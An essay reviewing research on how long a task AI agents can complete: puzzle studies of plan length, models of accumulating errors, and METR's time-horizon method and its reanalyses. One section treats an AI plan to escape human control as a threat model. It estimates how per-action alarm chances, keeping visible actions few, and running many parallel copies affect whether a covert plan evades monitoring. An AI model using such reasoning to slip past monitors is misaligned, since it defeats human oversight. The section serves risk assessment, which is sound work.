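The best-known experiment on plan length is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested models on four puzzles. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, and Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had no tools and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, most with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move.

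On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering began to drop sharply at seven or eight discs and soon reached zero. Two other results made this look like a failure of reasoning. Near that point, the models used fewer tokens even though they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt also made almost no difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the experiment explained most of the failures:

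- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so models scored zero for not doing the impossible.
- The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the grader accepted either.
- At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for only 12 or 13 discs.
- In a small trial, several models almost always succeeded when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs.

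The objection about River Crossing is clearly right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a later version. The output limit explains much less of the collapse. Lawsen acknowledges in a revised paper that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short to avoid writing long lists. But Shojaee and colleagues note that with eight discs, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. A model that only ran out of room or stopped early would have made only correct moves up to that point.

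*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to get everyone across. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, as it was in the Apple results, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move River Crossing.

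The models' success at writing a program suggests that they knew the method but made mistakes writing out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a test of reasoning should exclude tools, just as a maths exam might exclude integration software. That is reasonable for studying what a model can do unaided, but unaided performance matters less for judging risk, because a dangerous agent would probably have a computer. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models still collapsed on deep logic problems without tools, and that letting them run code largely prevented the collapse.

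Newer models still collapse, but on harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, each at several levels of difficulty. At level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed there but beat the other models at Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle it solved up to level 6. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact levels are probably out of date. The changes in ranking from puzzle to puzzle are more informative, because they suggest that a model has no single maximum depth that applies to all puzzles.

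A small, constant error rate per step produces an abrupt collapse in performance, so a collapse doesn't by itself show that a model relies on brittle pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues argue that it does, because a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

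n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step gives a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and 99.9% accuracy raises that to about 693 steps. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. For an 80% chance of success, the same accuracies allow about 22 and 223 steps.

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and 12 discs 2% of the time. On a chart of success against number of discs, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model's accuracy per move is the same at every size. To solve 20 discs half the time, a model could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

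Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely shows on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable plan ten times as long. Slow progress on short tests can therefore go with exponential growth in the length of tasks. (Other researchers have fitted constant failure rates to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps.)

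To separate execution from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

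Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and found that the model was more likely to make an error when the record contained past errors. They call this self-conditioning. Larger models performed better with a long record, but not with one full of mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

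Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single answer. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, several large models couldn't manage more than six. But these additions can be done in any order, so this part of the experiment measures reliability over a long list more than depth.

### Errors that cluster and errors that agents repair

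Even Apple's early results don't fit a constant error rate. If about half of the eight-disc attempts had gone wrong by move 40, the same error rate per move would mean solving the 31-move puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The model also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model draws on earlier text build up together until they cross a threshold, and the model then produces a wrong token. The formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of plausible directions in which an answer can go wrong. With two such directions it simplifies to

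accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with the constant-error formula when both give 50% at the same length.

| Length of task, relative to the 50% point | Constant, independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Half | 71% | 94% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 0.7% |

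If errors accumulate in this way, extrapolating from short tasks overestimates success on slightly longer ones. For a model with 94% accuracy at half the length, the constant-error formula would predict 88% at the full length, but the actual accuracy would be 50%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi task, they gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still fell along the predicted curve as the number of moves grew. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated noise, not failed reasoning. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves, so the fit alone is only moderate evidence for that conclusion. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, until they made the model follow one fixed method.

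Splitting up a task can prevent errors from accumulating. Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. For each move, they made several fresh calls to a model and chose among the answers by vote. Voting works well when errors are rare and independent. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least two out of three will be wrong less than 3% of the time. If each answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, at least two will be wrong about 65% of the time.

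In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that Checker Jumping has this second problem. Most moves were easy, but on a few of them a model was wrong more than half the time, and different models had trouble with different moves. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 checkers on each side (288 moves) 96% of the time but never solved the one with 15 (255 moves). Pushkin and Abbé then let the model work out eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagreed, so that a later contradiction could expose a bad move. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved both sizes every time, even though the number of moves in each solution stayed the same.

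Long procedures no longer require a very large model. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model, compute a cryptographic code through 196 dependent tool calls while carrying four exact numbers from one call to the next. It got 21 of the 34 completed runs right (62%), compared with the 14% that the constant-error formula would predict at 99% accuracy per step. This excludes 71 runs that never produced an answer, some of which the researchers had cut short during development. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. Errors clustered here too, and seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation.

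Outside puzzles, an agent can often repair a mistake. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps. If it fixes 19% of those errors before they do lasting damage, the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises only from 69 steps to 85. If it fixes 90%, that length rises to 693 steps, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. A 19% repair rate is realistic for a weak agent. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps in two tests of tool use.

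It is less clear how well stronger models correct themselves without outside help. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one comparison of older models, GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its own errors, while the most accurate model fixed only 17%, perhaps because its errors were harder. Feedback from the environment, such as an error message or a failed test, probably helps a lot.

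The simple formula gets the direction wrong on *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200, so it was still doing useful work after step 100. If every extra step were just another chance to fail, raising the limit would have helped much less.

### Plans that someone is trying to stop

Puzzles isolate the effect of length well, because the rules stay the same and a program can check every move. But the solver knows all the rules at the start, nobody is working against it, and a few lines of code can often replace the whole plan. A plan to escape human control would probably have none of these features. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's models had to find a vulnerability that nobody had told them about, and adding discs to a puzzle doesn't test that ability.

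The simple formula may be more useful for estimating the chance of getting caught than the chance of making a mistake. An intruding agent can often retry a failed command, but it can't undo an alarm that leads people to shut it down. If each visible action has a 1% chance of triggering such an alarm, a plan with 69 visible actions succeeds at most half the time, even if the agent carries out every step perfectly. If the chance is 10%, seven visible actions are enough to bring the success rate below half. Good monitoring could therefore stop a long covert plan by a very reliable agent, but a plan with only two or three visible actions might still succeed.

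These chances aren't independent either. Defenders may look more closely after one suspicious event, which makes later steps riskier for the agent, and the agent may learn which actions go unnoticed. Many copies of an agent could also try separately. If each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds would be 92%, unless early failures alerted someone.

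Whether a model fails at eight discs or completes a million moves without error is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is. A more relevant test would vary how many steps the agent has to discover for itself and how many of its mistakes can't be undone, while a monitor tries to stop it.

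## Timed human work: how the time horizon is built

Most real work doesn't divide into countable steps the way a puzzle does, so METR bases its time horizons on human completion time instead.

### Why METR chose human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025 version) introduced the time horizon to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and the agents of 2025 on one scale. No single benchmark could do this, because new models reach the top scores on benchmarks faster and faster. Some benchmarks also include only questions that the models of the day got wrong, which makes those models look worse compared with people than they are.

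Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second task and a 30-hour task on the same scale, in familiar units. Exam designers often use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is from test-takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues borrowed its mathematics but set each task's difficulty from human times, so the difficulty doesn't depend on how AI performs, and a new task can be placed on the scale before any AI attempts it.

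The scale works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On average they were, and the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later found almost no difference in difficulty for AI between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

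The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, the largest collection, supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 tasks, called SWAA, are single steps that take up to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to extend the trend back to 2019, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute.

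| Human completion time | Example from the suite |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom graphics-chip code |

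Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. This makes scoring consistent but leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than eight. They thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length.

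The people METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR records their screens. On HCAST tasks, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The 2025 paper used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded.

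A task's human completion time is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n completion times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale where ratios matter, and one very slow person affects it less than they would affect the ordinary average. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up.

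Lack of context lengthens the measured times. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A "one-day task" could therefore take an insider an hour or two.

People working on RE-Bench tasks had a fixed period to do as well as they could. METR counts each of these tasks as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When nobody has produced a usable time for a task, METR estimates one from quality-check runs, similar tasks or expert judgement. It did this for 21 of the original tasks, all from HCAST.

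### From agent runs to a horizon

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. METR first tries the model and scaffold together, called an agent, on a small set of practice tasks to find a setup that brings out its abilities, and then runs it on the main suite. Each agent attempted each task about eight times for the 2025 paper, and METR now uses six attempts. Software and human reviewers look for cheating and change the scores where necessary.

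Each attempt then counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that gets most of the way through an eight-hour research problem usually gets no credit. METR also gives similar tasks less weight. Nine similar crossword tasks, for example, count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the agent's results:

success probability = sigmoid(b × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's human completion time, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and b that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, b, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Under this formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^b.

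Rearranging it gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying that by 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Success rate | Horizon when h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 |
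|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result, so the last row shows only the value the formula implies.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a slope of about 1. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, as it was for the number of steps in the puzzle formula. A larger gap means the agent fails some quite short tasks and completes some very long ones, presumably because tasks of the same length differ in other ways that affect how hard they are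 for the agent.

### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, not the time an agent can work unattended. Agents need less time, partly because they often write in one go code that a person would build up in stages. Running for days without achieving anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, and looked at how the model did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task therefore matters a great deal to someone who wants to delegate a particular one.

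An AI with an eight-hour horizon also wouldn't be able to take over every job with an eight-hour day, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that a program can't score.

### From an hour to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. Among models from 2024 alone, the doubling time appeared to be about three months, but there were too few of them to show whether progress had sped up.

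Models improved partly because they recovered better from mistakes, which matters a lot on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed runs and found that 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an unsuccessful action. The same was true of only two of 32 failures for o1, a later OpenAI model, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and moved the tests to different software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because instructions were confusing or agents could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human baselines for only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

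| Model | Original suite: 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Time Horizon 1.1, as first published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the new estimates were inside the old intervals, but the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. It stayed at about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from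 the choice of tasks.

Models soon outgrew this suite too. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the exact estimate literally.

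The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks that the strongest agents fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. With the slope of 0.6 from the example above, a horizon of 5.3 hours implies that an agent completes 44% of eight-hour tasks, and a horizon of 66 hours implies 78%. The suite has only 31 long tasks, so luck in which ones METR included could easily shift the success rate by 15 percentage points either way. A modest error in the success rate therefore produces a very large error in the horizon.

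In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR needed longer tasks to tell much about how far ahead the best models were.

METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), introduced the TH2 tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, while others are more open-ended. It also reports that models did worse on the open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks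 that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Both news reports give the doubling time on the original chart as about four months, but the March 2025 figure was seven. Four months is close to the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the Time Horizon 1.1 figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. It confirms that progress is faster than the original trend but isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration.

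A rough check supports the faster rate. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Over the 20 months to November 2026, it would have grown to about seven hours if it had doubled every seven months, and to about 46 hours if it had doubled every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is much closer to the second figure.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A working month is about two doublings beyond a working week. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will reach the one-month horizon around the middle of 2027.

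### Why the trend is more reliable than a single horizon

METR tests all its models on largely the same tasks, so many errors affect every model in the same direction. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every horizon will be too long. If the true horizons were all half as long as the published ones, the doubling time would be the same, and models would reach any given horizon one doubling time later. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on a 3.6-month doubling time would be wrong by only about a year. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

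*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. We can therefore reasonably say that horizons on this kind of work have been doubling every few months, but not that a model with a 14-hour horizon is better than one with a 12-hour horizon.

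METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which eventually rises faster than an exponential. A curve that levels off would look the same as an exponential in its early stages, so we can't use these data to predict when growth might slow.

Errors that grow with task length matter more because they change the slope of the trend. METR relies most on estimated times for the longest tasks, and timing people on those tasks is expensive. Three 40-hour baselines on each of 20 tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, the newest models' horizons would appear about twice their true length, while older models' horizons would be unaffected. Horizons would then have doubled about every 4.6 months since March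 2025, instead of every 3.7. If METR instead gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check, those tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than the published trend.

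## Reanalyses: does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time their human completion time doubles. Statisticians, outside critics and METR's own staff tested this assumption in 2026. It holds fairly well for METR's software tasks as a whole, but fails for tasks of two to 30 minutes. For some other kinds of work, human time hardly predicts AI success.

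### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They wanted to estimate how hard each task is for AI without assuming that its length decides this, so they used item response theory, which estimates both students' abilities and questions' difficulties from exam answers. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, each student and each question gets one number:

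log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 higher than difficulty.

Here, AI models take the place of students, and tasks the place of questions. METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty depend on human time through any smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer. They also allowed each task, and each family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests. They estimated all these quantities together from the pattern of successes and failures.

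The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. An AI model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons are outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

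Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Their method beat a logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. For most individual AI models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The flat stretch may partly reflect which tasks METR included at those lengths, and another set of tasks might have a flat stretch at different lengths.

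Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good measure of ability at these tasks even where the number of minutes is wrong. This slightly weakens the case for using time horizons as a warning sign. If a horizon is nearly equivalent to an ability score, the human times mainly supply the units, and we shouldn't expect the horizon to predict much that an ordinary score on the same tasks wouldn't.

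It also complicates the claim that AI is improving exponentially. A fixed gain in ability multiplies the horizon, so the same results can look like a straight line when plotted as ability and an exponential when plotted as horizon. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. That seems right about capability in general, but the length of the tasks that agents can finish is still worth tracking for its own sake, and it has grown roughly exponentially.

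These data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and the largest worry about the shape of the curve is what happens beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks are almost equally hard for AI, a small improvement would take models from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon. If difficulty rises steeply in that range, horizons could stall while ability keeps growing at the same rate. Thomas Kwa of METR, the first author of the 2025 paper, cites a forecast by the AI Futures Project as an example of how much depends on such assumptions. Changing how quickly successive doublings get easier moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer to anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

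### How far one model's horizon can move

In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR tested how much horizons change under other reasonable methods. METR had just corrected a fitting mistake, and the correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to the choice of method because it failed few of METR's tasks.

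| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve for success against length | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | Up to twice as long |
| Use only private tasks | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others | Somewhat shorter for many recent models |
| Count every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | Little change |
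| Correct for random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% longer, but anywhere from 0 to 50% |

The choice of curve matters because, with the logistic formula, failing a few easy tasks can add hours to a model's 50% horizon. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula predicts that a strong model will pass very short tasks almost every time. If the model fails a few of them, the best fit is a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

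About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could in principle have seen them in training. Excluding them reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this nearly five-hour difference came from a handful of tasks, the machine learning research problems in RE-Bench. On four of these, success rates rose from 0–50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 86–100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence for cheating or memorisation is weak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench problems all involve optimising something, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at.

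Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry used tasks with more than one timing to estimate that 80% of individual baselines are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For METR's estimated times, the factor is about four. Overestimates outnumber underestimates among the tasks listed as longest, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This makes the best models' horizons too long.

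To estimate what the horizon would be without the errors, which can't be removed, Barry added extra random errors, recorded how the horizon changed as they grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes with all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only. These figures are rough, since the extrapolation goes beyond any data. Adding as much error as the data already contained left the horizon unchanged in some of the simulations and more than doubled it in others.

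METR's omission of failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length, but in November 2026 ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them made horizons 28–47% longer. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider but hardly changed the doubling times.

It is therefore unclear whether the published horizons for the best models are too long or too short. Barry found that reasonable changes to the method generally left them within METR's very wide intervals, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

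### Constant failure rates and the 80% horizon

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler formula in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of length h, the 50% horizon:

success probability = 2^(−t/h)

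This formula has only one adjustable number for each AI model, while METR's logistic formula has two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of maths problems that people solve by programming, notes that the logistic curve can fit more shapes but needs the extra number to do so.

Ord's formula assumes a constant failure rate, so the 80% horizon is always log₂(1/0.8), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close, at about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, while the formula gives almost four hours.

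A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out, allows the failure rate to change with the length of the task:

success probability = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is less than 1, the failure rate per minute is lower on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons imply a k of about 0.5, so the failure rate per minute halves each time a task becomes four times as long. The table shows what each formula implies for a model with a 12-hour horizon. The logistic column uses a slope of 0.6, as in the example in the previous section.

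| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.5 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 hours | 65 hours | 121 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves agree at 50% and 80% success but differ by almost a factor of two at 20%. METR's data can't show which is right, because a 20% horizon for a model this strong is far beyond the longest task. Barry found that the two curves were about equally good at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. The difference could matter for risk, because a 20% chance of success may be enough for an agent that can attempt a harmful project many times without getting caught.

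A failure rate that falls with task length can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't become more careful as they go on. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its 50% horizon is two hours on half of them and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 8.3 hours and its overall 80% horizon about 1.4 hours. That is about a sixth of the 50% horizon, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would make it about a third. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones account for almost all the successes at long lengths.

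There is good evidence for this kind of mixture. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if human time were all that mattered, an agent's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. This suggests that a given agent either consistently succeeds or consistently fails at most tasks, and a task's length only partly predicts which. Random errors in the human times also flatten the curve. After Barry corrected for them, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a sixth of its 50% horizon, which is closer to Ord's prediction but still well short of it.

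Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Moss's reasoning is that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that including the hard tasks should make the horizon much shorter. A tenfold error seems too large. METR fits its curve to the results of easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already reflects some of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian modelled the variation explicitly, and for the strongest AI models their curves almost coincided with the simpler ones. Most of Barry's alternatives made the 80% horizon longer. But Moss's point does apply to someone who needs an 80% chance of success on each individual task, because an average of 80% can include many tasks that the agent nearly always fails. Moss also finds that the correction would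 change forecasts by no more than about a year, since it shifts the level of the trend but not its slope.

### Other kinds of work

The same method gives very different horizons in some areas outside software. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which Kwa attributes partly to poor perception. A model with a one-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds at operating a computer by sight. If horizons double every seven months in both areas, visual computer use is about three to four years behind. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

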